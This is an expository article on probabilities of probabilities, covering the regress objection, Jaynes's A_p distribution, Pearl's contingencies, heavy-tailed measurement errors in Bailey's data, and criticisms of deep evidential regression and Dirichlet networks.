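Another objection, usually associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, is that if a probability needs a second probability to express doubt about it, the second needs a third, and so on without end. Savage accepted that people feel surer of some probabilities than others but, according to Kyburg, thought this feeling useful only for deciding which probabilities to revise when a set of them is inconsistent.

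*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) presents the regress as a dilemma. If a person stops at some level and gives exact numbers there, it is unclear why those numbers should be certain when the ones below them are not. A small error in them can change a decision, as it can at the bottom level. If the person refuses to give exact numbers at the top, they get a range of expected utilities, which they could have got by stating a range of probabilities in the first place.

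A commenter in the online discussion *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties* argues that uncertainty about a probability is meaningful only if it is about something in the world. For example, a coin drawn from a bag has an unknown bias, the bag contains an unknown mixture of coins, and the factory may have chosen that mixture in an unknown way. The modeller can stop adding layers of uncertainty when there are no more unknown facts worth including.

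This reply ends the regress, but it doesn't make the top layer reliable, because the modeller still has to choose that layer's numbers by judgement. The need for judgement is also a reason against stacking errors on errors through many layers.

### Ten heads in a row

The collapse argument concerns what a person needs for one decision about one event. A distribution over a probability matters when several events depend on the same unknown quantity. Ordinary probabilities can also look unnecessary when only one decision is considered. Jessica Hullman points out that a classifier penalised only for wrong labels needs to learn only the most likely label. Few people would conclude that probabilities are useless, because other decisions depend on them.

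Compare a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, where every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Both have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the first toss. The fair coin gives ten heads in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. For the other coin, we average p¹⁰ over all values of p:

∫₀¹ p¹⁰ dp = 1/11

Ten heads are therefore about 93 times as likely with the unknown coin. We can get the same probability for the unknown coin one toss at a time. The first head has probability 1/2, but it is evidence that the coin favours heads, so the second has probability 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. When we multiply the ten fractions, everything cancels except 1/11.

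| | Fair coin | Unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten heads in ten tosses | 1/1024 | 1/11 |
| Exactly five heads in ten tosses | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Heads on the eleventh toss, after ten heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |

The second layer also determines what information is worth. Suppose a person can bet $1 at even odds on either side of the next toss. Without further information, the expected profit is zero for both coins. Watching one toss of the fair coin doesn't change this. After watching one toss of the unknown coin, the person can bet on the side that came up and win with probability 2/3, for an expected profit of about 33 cents, so it would be worth paying up to that amount to see the toss.

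Even a single bet can depend on more than the mean if the offer is evidence. The essay *Two probabilities* describes someone offering to bet $200 that the millionth digit of pi is odd, against your $100 that it is even. If you give odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, the bet seems worth $50 to you. But the other person has probably looked up the digit, and the bet is not worth taking once you think "odd" is more than 2/3 likely. The same offer on a future toss of a fair coin would be worth taking, because nobody could have looked up the result.

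Kyburg could accept all of this. He proposed combining both layers into a joint distribution, and he acknowledged that keeping only the separate averages may lose information. For ten tosses, a forecaster could assign one ordinary probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences without mentioning bias. Collapsing the layers works if the forecaster averages over whole sequences, but it fails if they replace the unknown bias with 1/2 and then treat the tosses as independent.

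A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti explains why the second layer is still convenient. Suppose a forecaster thinks the order of heads and tails doesn't matter, so that for sequences of any length, two with the same number of heads are equally likely. The forecaster's probabilities must then be the same as if the coin had a fixed, unknown bias with some meta-distribution. One distribution over the bias can replace the 1,024 separate probabilities, and it also gives a probability for the eleventh toss.

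### Fresh and shared scales

If someone takes a new coin of unknown bias from the bag for every toss, the chance of ten heads falls back to 1/1024. Each coin's bias affects only one toss, so earlier results give no information about later ones. The extra probability of a long run of heads comes entirely from the tosses sharing one bias.

A scale parameter works in the same way. In the earlier example, σ was equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and it could either vary from case to case (a fresh scale) or be fixed but unknown (a shared scale). The two versions give the same prediction for any single error but very different predictions for 100 errors together.

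| For 100 errors | Fresh σ | Shared σ |
|---|---|---|
| Average number beyond ±3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Chance of none beyond ±3 | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of five or more beyond ±3 | 8% | 24% |
| Kurtosis of the average error | 3.02 | 4.92 |

When errors share a scale σ, they tend to be large together or small together. A shared scale is therefore riskier than separate scales for anyone who can survive two or three large errors but not five, and one wrong σ can make coverage wrong across an entire record.

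Averaging many errors helps much less when they share a scale σ, because the average becomes narrower but keeps the heavy-tailed shape of a single error. If each error has its own σ, the average of 100 errors is almost exactly normal, with a kurtosis close to 3.

The dependence is easy to overlook because the errors are uncorrelated. A large positive error is equally likely to precede a positive or a negative one. Only the sizes of the errors are related, and the correlation between their squares is 0.16 in this example.

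The two cases also differ in what a forecaster learns from an error. If all forecasts share one scale, a single error of 2 can make the forecaster more than 99% sure that σ is 1.5, which raises the probability that the next error falls outside ±3 from 2.3% to 4.5%. That probability stays at 2.3% if each forecast has a fresh scale. Many real cases are between these extremes. For example, temperature forecasts made during one heatwave may share an unknown scale, while forecasts for the next summer have another.

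### Jaynes's robot

For a coin, the second layer describes a physical bias. It is harder to say what it describes for a one-off question. The physicist E. T. Jaynes addressed this in *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of *Probability Theory*. He imagined a robot that had to search everything it had ever learned each time it met a new problem. He wanted a way for it to store general conclusions and forget the details behind them, as human brains do.

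Jaynes compared an honest penny with the question of whether there was ever life on Mars. A person might assign a probability of 1/2 to both heads and past life on Mars. But the person has examined the penny, and a few more tosses would barely change the first probability, while one discovery on Mars could change the second enormously. Jaynes's imagined reasoning robot must store how much new evidence would change each probability, as well as the number 1/2.

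Jaynes therefore introduced a proposition A_p for each p between 0 and 1. It means that the probability of A is p, whatever other evidence E one has:

P(A | A_p, E) = p

The robot stores a density f(p) over these propositions. Its probability for A is the mean, ∫₀¹ p f(p) dp. When new data arrive, it multiplies f(p) by the probability of the data given A_p and rescales the result so it integrates to 1. If f starts uniform, then after k heads in n tosses it is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the robot can discard the individual tosses and keep only the two counts. The probability of another head is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession in the chapter's title, and it gives the 11/12 after ten heads.

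This memory is adequate only if the robot knows how new evidence relates to old evidence. A commenter in *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties* gives the example of a friend whose tip raises the probability of a football win from 50% to 75%. If the friend repeats the tip, the probability shouldn't change again. A second friend's tip should count only to the extent that it is independent of the first. A robot that stored f(p) but not who gave each tip would count the same information twice.

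It is also unclear what A_p means for Mars. A penny can have a bias of 0.3, but Mars either had life or didn't. The essay *The Ap Distribution* compares the A_p propositions to basis functions, the simple functions that mathematicians combine to build more complicated ones. On that reading, f(p) describes how a state of belief would respond to evidence, and p doesn't have to correspond to any physical quantity on Mars.

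### Skyrms and Pearl on changing one's mind

The philosopher Brian Skyrms also connected the second layer with changes of belief and, Kyburg reports, considered it essential. Suppose a match has a 60% chance of cancellation if it rains and a 10% chance if it stays dry. A glance at the sky raises someone's probability of rain from 30% to 70%, though they can't say exactly what they saw. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that keeps the 60% and 10% fixed and changes only their weights. The probability of cancellation then rises from 25% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%) to 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%).

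Skyrms derived Jeffrey's rule by treating "my probability of rain is now 70%" as what the person has learned. The derivation uses Miller's principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* states as a weighted average of the possible probabilities, much like Kyburg's second premise. It also assumes that once the person knows whether it rained, their earlier probability of rain gives no further information about the cancellation. Kyburg thought this reasonable when the 60% and 10% come from known statistics, but unsuitable when those figures are in question.

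De Finetti distrusted talk of unknown probabilities for a different reason. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that he regarded probabilities as subjective degrees of expectation and thought no objective interpretation made sense, so in his view there was no true probability to be unsure of. Pearl credits de Finetti's *Probabilities of probabilities* (1977) with an alternative account, in which a person's probability is unsure if learning some other fact, which Pearl calls a contingency, would change it substantially.

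Pearl illustrates this with a football team. The team has a 40% chance of winning, plus 10 percentage points for each of three conditions that holds. There is a 40% chance that the star player avoids suspension, a 70% chance that the pitch is dry, and a 20% chance that the players receive a bonus. The average probability of a win is 53%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across the possible combinations of conditions. If the player is cleared and the forecast points to a wet pitch, the average rises to about 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points.

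This calculation uses only the ordinary model of the match. Pearl concluded that second-order probabilities need no separate notation, and *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) builds on this idea by treating them as conditional expectations of the original model.

However, the spread depends on which contingencies the modeller includes. If a hidden bell rings only if a coin lands heads, hearing it would move the probability of heads to 1, but the bell's existence is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event and uses its direct causes, along with other possible causes of whatever one has observed. The modeller must still choose how much detail to include. In a complete physical model of the toss, the probability of heads would vary between 0 and 1 depending on the starting conditions.

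Pearl also notes that reversing the causal arrows can change the spread without changing the joint distribution. In his account, the distribution over a probability therefore comes partly from a causal model, which the first-order probabilities alone don't determine. A stated spread means little unless the forecaster says what new information would change the forecast.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

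One contingency applies to every calculated probability, namely that the calculation is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied how this affects estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

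The formula applies the averaging rule from the collapse argument to two alternatives. Only the mean matters for the decision, but nearly all of it comes from the alternative that the report left out, so making the report's own figure smaller has almost no effect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With the same assumptions about flaws, the total would still be one in a million.

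Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the reasoning behind a one-in-a-billion risk estimate should raise the estimate. A flaw could also mean the risk is lower than stated, but the estimate has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. For an estimate close to 100%, the same doubt would lower the probability.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how often arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the top ones. They also describe a safety argument for an earlier collider that other researchers found to be flawed after the machine had run for five years. This evidence gives only a rough value for P(not A), but a second, independent argument can reduce the chance that every argument fails.

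P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate. In the example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in ten million would bring the total back to 1.1 in a billion, while raising it to one in ten would increase the total to one in ten thousand. Neither the formula nor the report provides this number, since the report's calculations assume that its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues accept that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

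## How often do stated uncertainties turn out too small?

Scientists have measured many quantities repeatedly, stating an uncertainty each time. If those uncertainties were right, the results would differ by about as much as the uncertainties predict. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested this on about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, while earlier studies had used a few thousand at most.

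### 41,000 measurements

Bailey used data from medical trials in the Cochrane reviews, particle physics, nuclear physics, and interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer. Every quantity had at least five measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. He kept results that scientists later retracted or amended, because each had been the best available when it came out.

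The true value of most of these quantities is unknown, so Bailey compared measurements with each other. For two results x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, he calculated the difference in units of their combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

For example, 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20, and their combined uncertainty is 5, so z is 4. He calculated z for every pair of measurements of the same quantity and weighted the pairs so that each measurement counted equally. If the errors were normal, independent and correctly stated, z would exceed 2 in 4.6% of cases and exceed 5 in about 6 cases in 10 million.

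A Student-t distribution fitted the differences far better than the other distributions he tried. The table gives its degrees of freedom and its scale parameter, which would be 1 if the stated uncertainties were normal and correct. The last column gives the value of z that 95% of differences fall below.

| Data | Degrees of freedom | Scale | z above 2 | z above 5 | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
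| Interlaboratory | 1.64 | 1.62 | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Nuclear physics | 1.99 | 0.90 | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 2.75 | 1.05 | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 3.30 | 1.18 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal distribution | infinite | 1 | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

Outside the interlaboratory data, the scale is close to 1. Scientists in these fields judge the size of their ordinary errors fairly well, but they make large errors much more often than a bell curve predicts. Again, a single correction factor is right at only one confidence level. In medicine, widening the bell curve by a factor of 1.8 gives the right 95% limit. But the widened curve puts 58% of differences above 1, compared with 47% in the data, and only 0.5% above 5, compared with 2% in the data.

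More careful work sometimes reduces the tails. When Bailey looked only at physical standards, such as length and mass, measured by six leading national laboratories, the degrees of freedom rose to about 10. The same laboratories' chemical measurements, such as mercury in salmon, still had only about 2. Interest in a quantity doesn't help much. *Why outliers are good for science* (Bailey, 2018) reports that 17% of the differences between measurements of Newton's gravitational constant are more than 5 times their stated uncertainty, although physicists have measured the constant carefully for over two hundred years.

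### Particle lifetimes and the error on the error

Hanson had earlier found a similar shape in 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles. He compared each measurement with the value recommended by the Particle Data Group, which reviews the field's results. The typical (root-mean-square) discrepancy was about twice the stated error. By a standard outlier rule, 6.6% of the measurements were suspect, whereas 0.7% would be expected for normally distributed data.

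The best-fitting Student-t distribution had 2.6 ± 0.9 degrees of freedom, which corresponds by Cowan's formula to an error on the error of about 44%, with a range of 38% to 54%. Bailey also estimated the distribution of individual measurements from that of their differences. His estimates of 1.5 to 2.8 degrees of freedom correspond to an error on the error of 42% to 58%. Both results are close to Cowan's view that systematic errors are commonly uncertain by several tens of percent, although they describe total errors, not only systematic ones.

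The evidence for the exact shape is weaker than it appears from these figures. Hanson calculated odds of 55,000 to 1 in favour of the Student-t distribution over a normal distribution whose width he also fitted to the data. Those odds depend mostly on one neutron measurement, 9.5 standard errors from the recommended value, and fall to 42 to 1 without it. The Particle Data Group had also excluded this measurement when it calculated the recommended value, which partly explains the large discrepancy.

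### Projections of population and energy use

Forecasts have done worse than measurements. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with the figures for 1985, and US government energy projections from 1983, 1985 and 1987 with the figures for 1990. The forecasters had given low, middle and high values without saying how likely the outcome was to fall between low and high. Shlyakhter assumed a probability of 68% and so treated half the range as one standard deviation.

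He then assumed that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, and gave t a meta-distribution. It is half of a bell curve, starting at t = 1 and falling off at a rate set by a parameter u:

f(t) = √(2/π) (1/u) e^(−(t−1)²/(2u²)), for t > 1

This function gives zero probability to a stated uncertainty being too large, unlike the gamma distribution behind the Student-t. Averaging over it gives a predictive distribution whose far tail falls off exponentially, roughly as e^(−|x|/u), where x is the error in stated standard deviations. A u of about 1 fitted a separate set of physical measurements, which widens the 95% interval from ±1.96 to about ±3.8 stated standard deviations. A u of about 3 fitted the projections, which widens the interval to about ±8.

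The energy forecasters' calibration didn't improve as 1990 approached. Their 1987 projections had somewhat smaller errors than their 1983 ones but also narrower ranges, so errors that were large relative to their ranges were about as common as before.

These curves leave out the worst failures. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) dropped about a quarter of the energy projections because they missed by more than 100 stated standard deviations, which the forecasting model's stated uncertainty couldn't explain. He also dropped countries whose population projections missed by more than 10 standard deviations. His chapter excludes 31 of 164 countries, while the journal article describes the same exclusion rule but keeps 19 fewer countries. Anyone who uses u = 3 to widen a new forecast is therefore assuming that its error won't be large enough to be excluded under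 these rules.

Excluding measurements may also explain why he found exponential tails and Bailey found power laws. Bailey points out that every earlier study reporting exponential tails had left out some measurements, and that one had rejected the most discrepant 20%.

The number of independent tests is also smaller than the number of projections. Shlyakhter treated the energy forecasts as mostly independent because their errors went in both directions about equally. But the forecasts were all for the same year and economy, and one unexpected change in prices could push some sectors up and others down.

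### Four explanations for the tails

A distribution over σ is the right correction if people misjudge their spread by varying amounts. Shared bias, blunders and selective publication could also affect how often stated uncertainties turn out too small.

Understating σ by the same factor everywhere would only widen the bell curve, so the factor must vary a great deal to produce heavy tails. Bailey suggests that it varies because of how scientists look for hidden errors, which is to repeat a measurement under different conditions and investigate if the results scatter too much. A large hidden error usually shows up this way, but it can escape by chance. In his model, doubling an already large error halves its chance of escaping if there are two independent checks, and makes escape about 500 times less likely if there are ten. Heavy tails would therefore mean that most measurements get few independent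 checks. The model also has to assume how common hidden errors of each size are before any checks, which no one can observe directly.

If two laboratories make the same mistake, subtracting one result from the other cancels it, so shared bias makes stated uncertainties look more accurate than they are. Bailey gives the example of Robert Millikan, whose 1913 value for the electron's charge used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. His own group's later results agreed with it, and the error became clear only in the 1930s, after other researchers had used a different method. In the larger data set, physics results published close together in time also agree better than results published further apart.

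Shlyakhter's study of physical measurements is less exposed to this problem. He compared each old value with a new one that was at least four times as precise, so a bias shared by the old experiments would show up if the new one was free of it. About 5% of the old values were more than four stated standard deviations from the new ones, roughly 700 times the rate expected under a normal distribution.

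In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. No sensible distribution over σ describes a blunder like that. Hanson mentions an alternative model in which most data are good and follow a bell curve, while a small share are bad and follow a much wider distribution.

Bailey argues that selection can't turn normal errors into heavy tails, even if journals prefer striking results, because scientists would have to discard millions of studies for every false 5σ result they published. The interlaboratory comparisons are stronger evidence, because they should be free of publication bias and still have the heaviest tails. Selection may even remove outliers, since researchers and editors question surprising results more closely than expected ones. In one comparison of length standards, the organisers withheld the results for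 one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results".

Selection therefore looks like a poor explanation for the tails, and shared bias mostly hides them. Misjudged spread is much harder to separate from blunders and from biases that differ between laboratories.

### Why the tail's shape doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a laboratory correctly states that its random error follows a bell curve with standard deviation u, but its equipment also has an unknown bias. If such biases follow a bell curve with standard deviation b across laboratories, the total error follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(u² + b²), which is 2u when b is 1.73u. A record with one result from each laboratory would look the same if there were no biases and every laboratory had stated only half of its random error. If b varies between groups of laboratories, the pooled errors form a scale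 mixture, with the same heavy tails that uncertainty about σ produces.

Blunders can produce the same shape. Suppose 85% of differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the other 15% are blunders that follow one with a standard deviation of 4. Then 15% of differences exceed 2, 7.3% exceed 3 and 3.2% exceed 5. Bailey's figures for particle physics are 16%, 7.5% and 2.4%. The mixture and the data differ by a larger factor beyond 10, where the mixture gives 0.2% and the data 0.4%, but few records contain enough differences of that size to tell the two explanations apart.

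The cause of an understated uncertainty still matters because different causes need different remedies. Averaging 100 readings instead of taking one reduces random error to a tenth, even if the laboratory misjudged that error, but it doesn't reduce a bias in the equipment. A second method can expose the bias, and rechecking the records can catch a blunder. Investigators usually find the cause through such checks rather than from the distribution. A team at Germany's national metrology institute took eight years to trace its discrepant value of Newton's constant to the electrical properties of one component.

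A Student-t distribution fitted to past disagreements can therefore predict how often the next measurement will disagree with the others, whatever the cause, but not how often all of them are wrong together. So Bailey treats past consistency as setting only a lower limit on how heavy the tails are.

### Does asking for a distribution make people less confident?

These records come mostly from experts who stated a value and a range. Some psychologists have suggested that people would be less overconfident if they had to give a probability for every possible outcome. In 2010, Haran and colleagues asked some participants for a 90% interval and others for a full distribution, then calculated 90% intervals from the distributions. The calculated intervals were wider than the ones people stated directly and contained the right answer more often.

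Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, point out that this comparison uses two different measures. People given a row of sliders may put a little probability on outcomes they consider impossible, just because the sliders are there. This would widen the calculated interval without making them any less confident.

They removed the problem by measuring confidence the same way for everyone. In ten preregistered experiments with about 11,000 participants, people predicted sports results or the preferences of other respondents. A randomly chosen group also filled in a distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence in their best guess from 1 to 9 and estimated the chance that it was right or, in most of the studies, close to the right answer. In one study they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on that guess.

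Participants were overconfident to begin with. In the second study, their guesses about football scores were within 5 points of the result 38% of the time, but they put the chance at about 60% on average. Filling in a distribution raised that estimate by about 4 percentage points compared with a control group that only made a guess, and by about 5 in each of the last two studies, which used basketball scores. The effect was small and not always significant, but none of the ten studies found that distributions reduced confidence. In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, the intervals calculated from distributions were still wider than the ones people stated directly, as in 2010.

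The last two studies also tested why. Participants who only ticked the ranges that could contain the answer showed no significant change in confidence, while those who then assigned probabilities became more confident. Over 60% of this second group gave some probability to ranges they had just left unticked, which supports the suspicion about sliders. Most people put the bulk of the probability near their original guess, and Hu and Simmons think seeing it there reinforced their belief. Their participants were online volunteers, so experts may respond differently.

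These experiments don't test a meta-distribution, because the participants gave probabilities for a score, which is a level 1 output, and nobody asked them how likely it was that their distribution was too narrow. A statistical model with a meta-distribution over σ also has to average over it, while a person can fill in the sliders and then state any confidence. The confound still applies to comparisons between models. If one model states an interval directly and another's interval comes from a distribution, a difference in width may reflect the format, so a fair comparison has to score both in the same way against the actual outcomes.

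## How does a learned model carry a distribution over its scale or confidence?

A neural network that predicts a quantity normally has one output, the centre μ of its prediction. In 1994 Nix and Weigend added an output for the variance, so that the network states a bell curve whose width can differ from case to case. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a case with outcome y is:

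loss = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

One term penalises wide bell curves, and the other penalises errors that are large compared with the stated σ.

This network gives a single value of σ for each input but doesn't indicate how reliable that value is. Designers can add a second layer of uncertainty by having the network output a distribution over σ, by comparing several networks, or by correcting the network's confidence after training.

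### A gamma distribution as an output

Networks with a variance output tend to make σ too small. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) show this with artificial data in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*. Their network predicted the centre almost perfectly, but its σ was much too small and didn't grow outside the range of the training data. σ can become too small when μ passes exactly through an isolated training case, because the error there is zero and the loss falls without limit as σ shrinks.

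Part of their remedy is to replace the variance output with two outputs, α and β, which define an inverse-gamma distribution over σ². This is the same as a gamma distribution over the precision 1/σ², so averaging over it gives a Student-t distribution. It has 2α degrees of freedom and a scale of √(β/α). The network now has three outputs for each input, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the Student-t, where Γ is the gamma function:

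loss = log Γ(α) − log Γ(α + ½) + ½ log(2πβ) + (α + ½) log(1 + (y − μ)²/(2β))

In Cowan's terms, the error on the error is r = 1/(2√α), so σ is uncertain by about 50% when α is 1 and by about 10% when α is 25.

The new loss penalises large errors less. With a normal distribution and σ = 1, an error of 5 adds 12.5 to the loss. With α = β = 2, which also gives a scale of 1, the same error adds about 5, so a single outlier has less influence on training. Detlefsen and colleagues combined the inverse-gamma output with three other changes. On four benchmark datasets, the most useful of the four were this output and a method of training on groups of neighbouring cases.

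In this network, α mainly describes the shape of the errors, so a low α doesn't show that training data were scarce. For the instrument with four past errors, by contrast, the degrees of freedom equalled the number of errors recorded. The network's loss averages over a separate σ² for each training case. If the noise near an input follows a single bell curve, the ideal α is infinite, but if the noise has heavy tails, the ideal α stays small however much data there is. Detlefsen and colleagues handle scarcity separately, by making the variance approach a preset value as the input moves away from the training data.

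A gamma distribution inside a network isn't always a meta-distribution. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) fits one to the squared errors, which follow a gamma distribution when the outcomes are normal and the variance is fixed. Its mean gives the variance. This distribution describes random variation in the errors, so it would be needed even if σ were known exactly.

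### Deep evidential regression

The centre can be uncertain too. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, have the network output a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which covers the mean and the variance together:

y ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/κ)

σ² ~ Inverse-gamma(α, β)

The four outputs are γ, κ, α and β. The predicted centre is γ, and κ expresses the network's confidence in that centre as an equivalent number of observations. Amini and colleagues write ν instead of κ, but the number of degrees of freedom is 2α, not ν. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) avoids this confusion by using κ. *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks* (2018) had already proposed a network with the same four outputs.

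We can integrate out the unknowns in two steps. For a given σ², the outcome varies around μ with variance σ², and μ varies around γ with variance σ²/κ. Averaging over μ therefore gives a normal distribution centred on γ with variance σ²(1 + 1/κ). Averaging that over σ² gives a Student-t distribution with:

degrees of freedom = 2α

scale² = β(1 + κ)/(κα)

Amini and colleagues also calculate two separate uncertainties from the outputs. The aleatoric variance is the average σ², and the epistemic variance is the variance of μ:

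aleatoric = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = β/(κ(α − 1))

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the Student-t plus a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2κ + α). The quantity 2κ + α is the "total evidence", which should be small where predictions are poor. Amini and colleagues chose this penalty because the more obvious penalty, based on the distance from a distribution with zero evidence, is undefined. The modeller chooses λ, and Amini and colleagues report that λ = 0 makes the network overconfident and that a large λ inflates its uncertainty too much.

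The method is attractive because it gives both kinds of uncertainty from one run of one network, while an ensemble has to run several networks for each prediction.

### One likelihood, many answers

The Student-t distribution has three parameters: a centre, a scale and a number of degrees of freedom. The network has four outputs, so different outputs can give exactly the same Student-t. Take α = 2 and compare two networks. One outputs β = 1 and κ = 1, and the other outputs β = 1.5 and κ = 3. The scale depends on β(1 + κ)/κ:

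1 × 2/1 = 2

1.5 × 4/3 = 2

Each possible outcome has the same probability under both networks, so both fit it equally well. But the epistemic variance is 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. The table extends the comparison, and every row gives the same Student-t distribution, with four degrees of freedom, a scale of 1 and a variance of 2.

| κ | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
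|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The likelihood determines the total variance but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) made this argument and showed that the penalty doesn't solve the problem. At α = 2, the total evidence is 4 for κ = 1 and 8 for κ = 3, so the loss is lower for the smaller κ unless the error is exactly zero. The loss keeps falling as κ and β shrink toward zero together, and in that limit all of the variance counts as epistemic, even if the outcomes are pure noise.

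Yet the method often gives sensible-looking results, so Meinert and colleagues studied what happens during training. They repeated an experiment by Amini and colleagues, training 50 networks from different random starts. The training data were 1,000 points from y = x³, with x between −4 and 4 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. As in the original experiment, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was large outside the range of these data.

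Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the speed of training. The penalty lowers κ in proportion to the current error, so κ falls fastest where the early predictions are worst. As the fit improves, the penalty has less effect, and κ stops well short of zero. The final κ therefore reflects how quickly the network fitted each region. That speed can be a useful sign of scarce data, but it depends on the details of training, and they conclude that only relative changes in the epistemic uncertainty are meaningful.

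The stated aleatoric uncertainty was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the whole Student-t was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues propose using that width for the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√κ as a rough indicator of the epistemic uncertainty. The networks also converged to α ≈ 2, although fitting normal noise requires a very large α.

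In another test, the noise was ten times larger on one side of a narrow pulse than on the other. The network's epistemic uncertainty about the curve should have been about equal on both sides, but it was lopsided because noise affected the penalty. Dividing the error by the predicted width made the epistemic uncertainty roughly symmetric.

In a third test, the network estimated distances from more than 27,000 indoor photographs. The original epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as the width of the Student-t. An ordinary network with a variance output behaved similarly. With longer training, its σ became less well calibrated but better at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Meinert and colleagues suspect that this explains the good results of deep evidential regression on such images, though they call the explanation speculative. They still see a use for the method when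 a high uncertainty only has to trigger a human check, because the exact value then matters less.

Later papers have mostly accepted the criticism. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which applies the method in particle physics, also notes that different parameters can give the same fit. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites Meinert and colleagues as showing that the best solution under the loss is degenerate, so the method's success is probably a by-product of how the training works.

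*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes a newer penalty that keeps training from stalling but doesn't address this problem. The penalty equals the squared error divided by the total variance, so it has the same value for every row of the table and can't be used to tell the rows apart.

*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, changes the outputs instead. The network predicts the number n of imaginary observations, along with their mean and scatter, and Bayes' rule converts these into the four parameters. This raises κ by n and α by n/2, so each α allows only one κ, and each Student-t can be divided into aleatoric and epistemic variance in only one way. But that division now depends on α, which describes the shape of the tails. Tail shape is hard to estimate and reflects the noise as well as the amount of data.

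### Dirichlet outputs

In classification, the unknown is a set of class probabilities that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over such sets, with one positive parameter αₖ for each class. If Φ is the sum of these parameters, the average probability of class k is αₖ/Φ, and a larger Φ concentrates the distribution around the average. For two classes, the Dirichlet distribution is the one that Jaynes's robot stores after tossing a coin.

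A Dirichlet network outputs the αₖ instead of the probabilities. If every αₖ is 1, all sets of probabilities are equally likely. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives K/Φ as the usual measure of uncertainty, where K is the number of classes. This ratio equals 1 when the network has no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a network classifies photographs as dogs, wolves or foxes. Outputs of (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give a dog an average probability of 80%. The uncertainty K/Φ is 0.3 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The standard deviation of the dog probability is 12 percentage points for the first and 4 for the second.

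If the photograph shows a dog, the log penalty on the averaged prediction is −log 0.8 = 0.223 for both outputs. The likelihood of single labels therefore can't determine Φ at all, so the ambiguity is more complete than in deep evidential regression. If designers instead penalise the average loss over the Dirichlet distribution, the penalty is 0.236 for (8, 1, 1) and 0.224 for (80, 10, 10). This loss favours the more concentrated output, as Bengs and colleagues identified.

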